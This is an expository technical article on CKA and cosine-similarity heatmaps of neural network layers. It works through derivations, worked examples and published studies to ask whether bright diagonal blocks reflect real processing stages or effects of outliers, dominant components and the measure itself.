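# Block structure in layer-similarity heatmaps: real processing stages or effects of measurement

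## Layer-similarity heatmaps and the blocks seen in them

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer-similarity heatmap shows how similar the layers' outputs are. To make one, researchers run a set of inputs through the network, record the outputs (the activations) of every layer, compute a similarity score for each pair of layers, and colour a square grid with the scores. The cell in row 20 and column 50 holds the score for layers 20 and 50. The cells on the diagonal always have full brightness because each compares a layer with itself. Many heatmaps also have bright squares along the diagonal, called blocks. A block is a run of consecutive layers that all score high with one another and lower with the layers outside it. The usual score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation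 Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

Researchers often interpret a block as a stage, a run of layers that do one kind of computation, different from that of the layers before and after it. In *Similarity of neural networks representations*, Nicolini (2026) computed two CKA heatmaps for Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer language model, one as it answered 100 school maths problems and one as it answered 100 philosophy questions. Both maps have a wide bright square in the middle, and their scores correlate above 0.97. Nicolini labels layers 19 to 49 a "reasoning module", with an encoder before it and a decoder after it.

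The heatmap cannot show whether the square corresponds to a real stage in the network. Nicolini acknowledges that CKA is correlational, so it measures which layers' states are similar, not which states cause which. The square's edges also depend on the method used to find them. By eye, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 55, but one grouping algorithm picked out layers 34 to 50 and another picked out layers 19 to 49, all from the same kind of matrix.

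*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) examines thirteen language models from six families, with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters, and finds blocks along the diagonal across architectures and sizes. It also finds high similarity between early and late layers, which is hard to reconcile with a simple sequence of separate stages.

### From activations to a score

The representation matrix $X$ of a layer has one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column per feature. The inputs may be images or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). A second layer has a matrix $Y$ with the same inputs in the same order, but it may have a different number of columns. Feature 7 of one layer need not correspond to feature 7 of the other, so subtracting one matrix from the other would mean little. CKA avoids this problem by first comparing the inputs with each other within each layer, then comparing the resulting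 similarities between layers.

The first step is centering: subtract from every column its mean, so that each row records how an input differs from the average input. The next is the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top .$$

An entry of $K$ is large and positive when the layer places two inputs on the same side of the average, and negative when it places them on opposite sides. Both Gram matrices are $n \times n$ regardless of layer width, so they can be compared entry by entry.

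The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent, does this by multiplying matching cells and adding up:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $H$ is a matrix that performs the centering, in case $X$ and $Y$ still have their means. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides that out. Write $s_{KL}$ for the HSIC of the two layers, and $s_{KK}$ and $s_{LL}$ for the HSIC of each layer with itself. Then

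$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s_{KL}}{\sqrt{s_{KK}\,s_{LL}}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The form on the right holds for centered $X$ and $Y$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This version is called linear CKA because it uses plain dot products. It is the cosine similarity of the two centered Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It equals 1 when the vectors are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal.

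### A calculation with four inputs

Suppose two layers with two features each process four inputs.

| Input | Layer X | X centered | Layer Y | Y centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| C | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

The dot products of the centered rows give the Gram matrices:

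$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4&0&0\\-4&4&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching cells and adding gives 4 × 4 from the upper corner and 4 × 1 from the lower one, 20 in all. The squares of the entries add up to 8 for $K$ and 68 for $L$. HSIC would divide each of these sums by $(n-1)^2 = 9$, but the nines cancel, and

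$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{8\times 68}} \approx 0.857 .$$

Both layers separate A from B and C from D. The score is below 1 only because the layers differ in how far apart they place A and B. By contrast, a third layer, W, might have a single feature equal to 1 for A and B and to −1 for C and D. W then gives the same value to inputs that X separates, so the products cancel and CKA between X and W is 0.

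### Changes that leave the score alone

CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations, which include rotations, reflections and reorderings of the features, and to uniform scaling. For example, rotating layer X by 90 degrees moves A from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and moves the others with it. Every dot product stays the same, so $K$ does too, and CKA between the old layer and the rotated one is exactly 1. Multiplying all of X by 10 makes its Gram matrix 100 times larger, but the denominator of CKA grows by the same factor, so CKA does not change.

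Stretching one feature, however, lowers the score. Layer Y above is layer X with its first feature doubled, plus a shift that centering removes, and the score dropped to 0.857. One could object that it should not have dropped, because the next layer's weights could halve the feature again and the network would compute the same function. Perhaps, then, a good measure should ignore every invertible linear map, including stretches. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures, does ignore them.

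*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two arguments against that choice. One is a theorem about layers with at least as many features as there are inputs. If two such layers have the same width, and the rows of each representation matrix are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map carries one layer's rows to the other's. A measure unaffected by such maps must therefore give both layers the same score against any third layer, however differently they arrange the inputs. Nicolini points out that current language models have 4,096 to 16,384 features per layer, while a typical sample has between a thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, so the theorem applies to samples at the lower end of that range. It probably applies to the Qwen3.6 maps too, since Nicolini computed the score separately for each answer, and an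 answer to a school maths problem seldom has as many tokens as that model has features (5,120).

The other argument is that scale carries information. Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The first principal component is the direction in which these points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In layer Y, the first principal component is the first feature, and it holds 80% of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues observed that networks with different random starting weights end up with similar large principal components, and that training by gradient descent is sensitive to scale. They wanted a measure that gives more weight to directions with more variance. CKA does this, but as a result a single direction with very high variance can dominate the score.

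### The layer-matching test of 2019

CKA became standard largely because of one experiment in that paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, an image classifier that slides small filters across a picture, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted a success if both were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would succeed about one time in nine.

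| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (no normalization) | 22.2% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

The gap is very large, and the HSIC row suggests that much of it comes from the normalization. But the result holds less well for transformers, the architecture behind current language models and the subject of most recent heatmaps. The same paper repeats the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with twelve sublayers. Every measure did better than chance on these encoders. Researchers usually record activations for a language model's heatmap just after a sublayer has added its output to its input. For activations taken at that point, linear CKA found the right partner 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for one form of CCA.

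The test is also narrower than its later use. It measures whether layers at the same depth in different networks resemble each other more than layers at different depths do. It doesn't show whether two layers of one network, such as layers 20 and 50, do the same job when their similarity score is high.

### Following one token through the residual stream

Transformers allow a simpler kind of heatmap because of how their layers connect. Each layer computes something from the current vector of a token and adds the result back:

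$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector on entering layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ stands for the layer's computation, which also draws on the other tokens. The running sum is the residual stream. All its states have the same number of features, and feature 7 at layer 20 is the same slot as feature 7 at layer 50, so one can compare a token with itself directly:

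$$\cos\big(h^{(i)},h^{(j)}\big)=\frac{h^{(i)}\cdot h^{(j)}}{\lVert h^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}.$$

The norm $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector. Averaging the cosine over many tokens or images gives one cell of the heatmap. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) explains that, for neighbouring layers, a cosine of 1 means the layer in between left the token's information unchanged, and 0 means the vectors before and after are at right angles. Strictly, a cosine of 1 means only that the direction is unchanged, since the length may differ. Norms matter because adding a short vector to a long one barely changes its direction. In the OPT family of language models, *Deja Vu* (2023) found cosines close to 1 across single layers and traced them to the stream being much longer than what a layer adds to it.

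*Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) explains how cosine similarity differs from CKA. The cosine is calculated for one input at a time, without using relations between inputs. It ignores changes in length but responds to rotation. When layer X is turned by 90 degrees, CKA is 1 but the cosine is 0 for all four inputs. Jiang and colleagues expected little rotation between the layers of a transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, the two measures followed the same trend across depth.

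The cosine can also be high when two layers group the inputs in unrelated ways. If we give W a second feature that is always 0, then add 100 to the first feature of every input in both X and W, all four cosines exceed 0.9999, although the groupings are still unrelated and CKA is still 0. Nicolini lists this shared offset as a weakness of cosine heatmaps, along with their dependence on the order of the features and their inability to compare layers of different widths. Heatmaps made from raw vectors keep the offset, but Jiang and colleagues removed it by first subtracting the average over all samples.

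### Bands, checkerboards and blocks

In the simplest pattern, neighbouring layers are the most similar and similarity falls steadily with distance, so the heatmap is brightest along the diagonal and fades away from it. *OrthoRank* (2025) shows this pattern in cosine heatmaps for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. A heatmap for DeiT-S trained on ImageNet also shows it, and Jiang and colleagues call it a ridge. We would expect this pattern, even without distinct processing stages, if every layer changed the representation by a similar amount.

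A checkerboard pattern in a heatmap comes from the network's architecture. In a residual network (ResNet), an image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, researchers can record activations after the addition or inside one of these blocks. Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded after the addition resemble one another but not those recorded inside the blocks, so bright and dark cells alternate. They also found a checkerboard in their translation models, where attention sublayers (which move information between tokens) resembled one another more than they resembled the feed-forward sublayers between them. Recording only one kind of layer removes the alternation.

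Within a block, the similarity score stays high even between the first and last layers, then drops over one or two layers at the block's edge. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports an unusually clear example in a twelve-layer language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. The average CKA is 0.808 among layers 1 to 5, 0.998 among layers 6 to 12, and 0.060 between the two groups. Layers 4 and 5 have a CKA of 0.938, but for layers 5 and 6 it is only 0.162. Few blocks have such sharp edges. In DeiT-S trained on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the band widened into a plateau over the later layers, and where such a plateau appears to begin depends partly on the colour scale.

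### Three readings of a block

The strongest interpretation of a block is that it is a processing stage. *Loop to Look Better* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to choose which part of an image encoder to run several times. It treats a bright block in a CKA heatmap as a set of adjacent layers with "aligned transformations", which in Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave layers 17 to 30. However, the paper infers this alignment from a measure that compares the states layers produce. Two consecutive states can be alike simply because the layer between them changed little, whatever operation it performed.

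In an early example, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network, and the deep network was less accurate than one with doubled layers (91.3% against 94.8%). This block of similar layers marked depth that the network did not use. If a block is a processing stage, its edges should matter when someone deletes, repeats or reorders layers, so testing for a stage requires intervening on the network.

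A more modest reading is that the block reflects a real feature of the geometry without being a processing stage. The inputs keep roughly the same arrangement over many layers, but this doesn't show what the layers compute. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) mostly keep to this reading for TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 272 datasets, they found a bright block in the middle of its 24 layers in both CKA and cosine similarity, which they describe as "relative mid-depth stabilization". The number of directions needed to hold 90% of the variance rises before the block, stays high through it and falls near the output, so a different kind of measurement supports the same division.

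*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) falls between the two readings. It interprets a bright block as a region of "coherent geometry" and uses CKA to locate transitions between "processing regimes", but it also needs four other diagnostics to set the boundaries. The stable geometry within a block may also be very simple. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith gave the first systematic description of blocks in image networks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). They linked the blocks to a single dominant principal component that passes from layer to layer.

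The block, or much of its brightness, may come from the similarity measure or the choice of inputs rather than from a real processing stage. The choice of tokens can determine what the heatmap shows. In the two language models in *OrthoRank*, ordinary tokens give a diagonal band, but the first token's state hardly changes direction after an early layer, so a heatmap of that token alone would be one large bright square.

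The score that indicates no similarity is also uncertain. *TextNCA* (2026) reports CKA for a small language model that updates its state in twelve steps, measured on 2,048 tokens. Random pairs score about 0.20, so a score of 0.20 on that map is no evidence of similarity. The model has three stages of four steps by design, so the true boundaries are known. The bright cluster, where every score is above 0.85, runs from the last step of stage one to the first step of stage three, crossing both boundaries. The contrast in the map comes mostly from the very first and very last steps, which resemble no other steps.

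Part of such a floor can come from the usual estimate of HSIC, which includes the comparison of each input with itself. These self-comparisons add a spuriously large value, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance*. A block that is bright for this reason should fade with a corrected estimate or a larger sample, but one that reflects the network's geometry should remain in both cases.

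## How one direction or a few datapoints can set the similarity score

CKA gives extra weight to high-variance directions, and that weight grows steeply with variance. If two layers share one direction that holds a fifth of the variance in each, they can score 0.86 even when they are otherwise unrelated. One very large input can have the same effect. An outlier in only one of the two layers instead pulls the score towards 0. These effects follow from a formula for CKA in terms of principal components.

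### CKA as a sum over pairs of components

For this purpose, each principal component of layer X consists of a list of positions and a size. The list $u_i$ has one number per input and records where the inputs lie along component $i$, rescaled so that the list has length 1. The size $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the squared positions before the rescaling, which is proportional to the variance that the component explains. Write $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the same two things in layer Y. The Gram matrices are then sums over components:

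$$K = XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top = \sum_j \mu_j\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

CKA multiplies matching cells of $K$ and $L$ and adds up the results. For one component from each layer, this gives $\lambda_i\mu_j(u_i\cdot w_j)^2$. The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so its square is 1 when both components arrange the inputs in the same way (or in mirror image) and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. The denominator is simpler. Components of the same layer are at right angles to each other, so only the product of each component with itself remains, and $\lVert K\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the $\lambda_i^2$. Putting the pieces together gives the form that Kornblith and colleagues derived:

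$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

Suppose two layers have the same components with the same variances. Component 1 then adds $\lambda_1^2$ to the numerator and component 2 adds $\lambda_2^2$, so a component with ten times the variance of another has a hundred times its weight. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the weight grows with the fourth power of the standard deviation, as Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. One form of CCA has the same numerator with every $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set to 1, so the smallest component counts as much as the largest.

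The four-input example from the previous section fits the formula. Layers X and Y share both components, with sizes 2 and 2 in X and 8 and 2 in Y. The numerator is 2 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 20, the denominator is √(8 × 68), and the score is 0.857, as before. Layer Y's first component has 80% of the variance but 94% (64/68) of the sum of squared sizes.

### A shared direction with a tenth of the variance

Let two layers share their first component exactly, and let it hold a fraction $s$ of the variance in each. The remaining variance is spread evenly over 100 further components in each layer, and none of these is related to any component of the other layer. Each small component then has size $(1-s)/100$, and a hundred of them add $100\times((1-s)/100)^2 = (1-s)^2/100$ to the sum of squares. Only the shared component contributes to the numerator, so

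$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/100} .$$

| Variance in the shared component | Variance that is unrelated | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.99 |

Squaring gives variance less weight the more components it is spread across. At $s = 0.1$, the unrelated components together hold nine times as much variance as the shared direction but have less weight. With 1,000 unrelated components, the shared direction needs only about 3% of the variance to bring the score to 0.5.

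If the first components of the two layers are similar but not identical, the score is multiplied by the squared cosine between them. Nguyen and colleagues observed that CKA approaches this squared cosine as the first component's share of the variance approaches 1. In the example, the score is already 0.99 times the squared cosine when the share is only 50%.

CKA between a layer and a copy of it with some components deleted is the square root of a fraction, the sum of the squared variances of the remaining components divided by the same sum for all components. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports such a comparison on synthetic data in which the components' standard deviations fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first component has about 61% of the variance. Deleting that component lowered CKA with the original from 1 to 0.273, and deleting the first two lowered it to 0.136. A version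 of CKA corrected for small samples gave 0.262 after the first deletion, so sample size was not the cause. By the same formula, a copy that kept only the first component would still score 0.96, despite losing 39% of the variance and all but one dimension.

A few components also seem to set the score in trained language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares each layer with its neighbours in several models, including two Llama 2 chat models. The average CKA closely followed the correlation between the layers' top three components. In one model, both stayed high except for sharp drops at layers 4 and 12. The first component was almost unchanged from layer to layer, even at the drops, so the second and third components must account for the drops. The edges in a heatmap can therefore depend on different directions from the one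 that keeps the score high elsewhere.

### One token among 512

A dominant component can reflect a single token rather than a general pattern in the inputs. Suppose a layer holds vectors for 512 tokens, where 511 have length 1 and one has length 100 and is at right angles to the rest. The long vector contributes 10,000 to the sum of squared lengths and the others contribute 511, so it accounts for about 95% of the variance. Centering hardly changes this. The first principal component separates that token from the others and captures almost nothing else.

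Take a second layer in which the same token is large. Each Gram matrix has one cell with the value 10,000, and no other cell exceeds about 1 in size. Squared, the big cell is 100,000,000, while the 511 × 511 cells for the ordinary tokens add up to at most 261,121. CKA between the two layers is therefore at least

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000 + 261{,}121} \approx 0.997,$$

however the two layers arrange the other 511 tokens. The large token need not even point the same way in both layers, because CKA ignores rotations.

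Much smaller outliers are enough to set the similarity score. In the next table, the length of the large token varies, and the other tokens' variance is spread evenly over 100 components that are unrelated between the layers.

| Length of the large token | Its share of the variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 95% | above 0.999 |

A larger sample reduces the effect of a single outlier, because the outlier then accounts for less of the variance. It does not help if every text contains an outlier, as happens when a language model gives the first token of each text an extreme norm. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 the first component accounts for 96.66% of the variance over all tokens, but 3.89% when the first position of each text is left out. With 100 unrelated components, the formula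 gives a score above 0.99 for the first figure and 0.14 for the second.

### An outlier in only one layer

What happens when one layer has the outlier and the other does not? Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, answered this with a theorem about moving some of the inputs. Start with a centered representation matrix $X$ and pick a subset $S$ of its inputs. Make a copy in which the inputs in $S$ stay where they are and all the others move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows without limit, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

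$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)} .$$

The terms are as follows.

- $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs in $S$, those that stay put. The first factor equals 1 when half the inputs stay and falls towards 0 as $S$ gets smaller.
- $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the inputs in $S$, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length over all inputs. Their ratio measures how far the subset lies from the centre of the data compared with a typical input.
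- $\mathrm{PR}(X)$ is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which estimates how many dimensions the data effectively fill. It equals 1 when one component has all the variance. When several components have equal variance, it equals their number.

The result does not depend on the direction of the move or the labels of the inputs. Davari and colleagues prove the theorem by writing HSIC as a sum over pairs of inputs, sorting the pairs by whether both, one or neither moved, and keeping the highest powers of $c$. The spectral formula gives a shorter derivation. When $c$ is very large, the move dominates the copy, so a single component has nearly all of the copy's variance. The list of positions for that component, $w$, has only two values, one for the inputs that moved and one for those that stayed. CKA then reduces to $\sum_i\lambda_i(u_i\cdot w)^2/\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$,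 which simplifies to the expression above.

The first corollary extends the theorem to subsets with more than half of the inputs. The second covers an outlier, where $S$ is one input and the first factor is $1/(n-1)$. After centering, moving all the other inputs one way is the same as moving that input the opposite way. In layer X of the four-input example, the limit for moving input A is 1/3 × 1 × √2, or about 0.47. For 512 tokens, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 10/511, or about 0.02. For 10,000 inputs it is 0.001. In each case, every input except one has the same position in both layers.

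Davari and colleagues expect the remaining factors to be small in practice, partly because weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) keeps activations small. That reason is weak, since shrinking all activations by the same factor leaves the ratio in the second factor unchanged. The result for outliers holds without it, because the ratio is about 1 for a typical input and the factor $1/(n-1)$ makes the limit small.

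The third corollary concerns two groups of inputs separated by a flat boundary. If one group moves parallel to the boundary, no input crosses it or gets closer to it, so the same linear classifier works on both versions with the same margin. The limit still applies. The move doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. CKA can thus be very low between two layers even when the rest of the network would compute the same thing from either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) has a similar proposition for whole networks. Linear CKA tends to 0 for some pairs that compute the same function and are exactly aligned by the paper's own criterion.

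### Two point clouds and one CIFAR-10 image

The theorem describes a limit, so in practice it matters how far the inputs have to move. Davari and colleagues first tested this with artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose centre was 1.1 units away, so that the cubes did not overlap. They then moved the second cube in a random direction and compared the result with the original. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though no point had moved relative to the others in its cube. The theorem's limit for these two cubes is about 0.11.

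They repeated the test with a version of CKA that uses a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, in which the similarity of two inputs decreases with the distance between them. Its score also fell below 0.2, unless the kernel was so narrow that only near neighbours counted as similar. But in the 2019 layer-matching test, the same narrow kernel found the right layer only 80.6% of the time, well below linear CKA.

Their second test used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the activations of 10,000 training images just before the output layer and fitted a linear classifier, which got about 91% of them right. Then they moved the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

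Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to be moved much further. In the spectral formula, an image moved a distance $c$ adds a component of size about $c^2$, while the original data contribute $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. The two are equal when $c$ is about $\sqrt{n/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}$ times the typical length of an activation vector, and CKA is then about 0.71. For 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 9, which ten tight and evenly spaced classes would have, that distance is 58 typical lengths. For 512 tokens and a participation ratio of 100, it is only about 7. A single input can therefore dominate CKA more easily when the sample is small, so heatmaps made from a few hundred tokens are much more vulnerable than those made from a large image set.

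Davari and colleagues added these shifts by hand, and they say such shifts may never occur in many applications. They also retrained whole networks to change their heatmaps with little loss of accuracy. Whether a network produces large shifts by itself has to be tested. They note that earlier work had already traced blocks in image networks to a few dominant images.

### How the two effects make a block

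An outlier shared by several consecutive layers raises their similarity scores with each other and lowers their scores with every layer that lacks it, which produces a bright square with sharp edges in the heatmap. The table gives the scores for 512 tokens when the outlier, where present, has 100 times the length of the other tokens and the participation ratio of the ordinary tokens is 100.

| Where the outlier is | The other 511 tokens | CKA |
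|---|---|---|
| In both layers | Unrelated arrangements | above 0.999 |
| In one layer | Identical arrangement | about 0.02 |
| In neither layer | Identical arrangement | 1 |

The first two rows are in the wrong order if we judge by 511 of the 512 tokens. If a 24-layer model creates such an outlier at layer 6 and removes it at layer 21, its heatmap will show a block from layer 6 to layer 20 with edges one layer wide, whether or not the processing of ordinary tokens changes at either point. A dominant direction that many inputs share can produce the same pattern.

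The masked-token model from the previous section has scores of about this size, averaging 0.998 inside its later block and 0.060 between its two groups of layers. Both numbers could result from a dominant component that appears between layers 5 and 6, or from a rearrangement of all the inputs at that point. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to check how much variance the first component has on each side of the edge and which inputs it separates.

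The edges of such a block still mark a real event in the network, since something at layer 6 wrote a very large vector. But the block shouldn't be taken as evidence about all the tokens.

### What remains after deleting 97% of the components

If a few components set the score, removing most of the others should have little effect on it. Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT, a transformer for text whose layers have 768 features. They deleted principal components from the last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they measured the distance from the original layer and trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the distance exceeded that between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

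| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When CKA first registered the damage, only about 23 components were left and the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Procrustes distance did better. It rotates one layer's points to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. When two layers differ only in the spread of their components, it adds up the squared differences in spread, so large components dominate it less than they dominate CKA. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar deletion test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. In that test, CKA registered the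 damage only after an average of 99% of the components had been deleted.

A late threshold partly reflects how much two training runs differ under the measure, so it is not purely a fault of the measure. Projection-weighted CCA changes after little deletion, but it is also sensitive to random starting weights. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10.

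Ding and colleagues then compared the measures more systematically. They ranked pairs of representations from large sets by distance and by difference in classifier accuracy, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. When the representations came from different layers and different training runs, CKA did best, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.76 and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. When components had been deleted, CKA did worst, at 0.75 compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for the other two. The first result gives some support for using CKA in heatmaps, which compare layers at different depths, but it shows only that CKA tracks large differences in what a simple classifier can extract. Someone who reads a block as a processing stage is claiming that its layers hardly differ, and the deletion test shows that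 a lot can change before CKA detects it.

### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately, and they give reasons beyond those in the previous section. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the large components, and these distances are meaningful, since image-generation methods such as style transfer work by matching them. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to two networks that share only their large components as to two that share only their smallest ones. Networks trained from different starting weights also have only a few dimensions in common. Near the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier, they shared about ten, one for each class. The many small components mostly differed from run to run, as expected if much of their content is noise. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge, however, that other weightings may suit some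 settings better.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, put the argument on a formal footing. Suppose someone wants to predict a target $z$, one number per input, as a weighted sum of a layer's features. They choose the weights $v$ to make the prediction $Xv$ line up with the target, but they pay a penalty for large weights:

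$$\max_v\;\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xv - \tfrac{b}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

The best weights are $X^\top z/(nb)$, so the predictions are proportional to $Kz$. The other layer's predictions are likewise proportional to $Lz$. The agreement between the two sets of predictions is their dot product, $z^\top KLz$. Its average over random targets that are uncorrelated from one input to the next is the sum of the products of matching cells in $K$ and $L$. Dividing this sum by the geometric mean of the same quantity for each layer with itself gives exactly linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the same steps give CCA.

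A component with large variance is easy to read because small weights are enough to pick it up. CKA weights components by variance, so it measures how much two layers agree on what is easy to read. This is a sensible measure when later parts of the network can only use strong signals, or when noise would drown out weak ones.

The argument has two conditions that matter for heatmaps. First, all targets count equally, including ones nobody would care about. In the 512-token example, the prediction $Kz$ for almost any target is large for the outlier and next to nothing for the other tokens. Two layers with that outlier agree on nearly every such prediction, so the high score is correct by its own definition but gives little information about text. Second, the argument concerns what a reader could extract from the layers, whereas calling a block a processing stage is a claim about mechanism.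 *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and its relatives compare linear readouts and were never meant to show that two systems have the same internal mechanism.

Variance can also be a poor guide to what a network uses, even without outliers. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two independent yes-or-no facts about its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). It learned both perfectly, and its last step treated them alike. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. CKA's formula turns a tenfold difference in variance between components into a hundredfold difference in weight. Under a related measure, representational similarity analysis, the network looked very similar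 to one trained on the easy task alone and very different from one trained on the hard task alone. The variance gap was partly due to the order of learning, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard task first.

Lampinen and colleagues do not recommend ignoring variance instead. In that network, the output depends on only two dimensions of the layer, so a measure that weighted all dimensions equally would mostly compare noise. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that changing the metric alone can solve the problem.

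The weighting is easiest to defend when the large components separate many inputs in ways that later layers use, as the ten class directions of an image classifier do, and hardest when the largest component separates one token or a handful of images from everything else. Some researchers now remove the most variable features before computing the score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models react to altered inputs, ranks features by their variance on the unaltered inputs and drops the top five from both sets of activations, citing Davari and colleagues as the reason. This works when the excess variance is in a few features. It would not remove a dominant direction spread over hundreds of features, and removing the first principal component would then be a more direct check.

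## What skip connections and growing norms do to the heatmap

In most transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. For Gemma 2 27B, a language model with 46 layers, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports an average norm of about 940 at the first layer, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. This growth cannot change a heatmap by itself, because multiplying every token's vector by the same number changes neither cosine similarity nor CKA.

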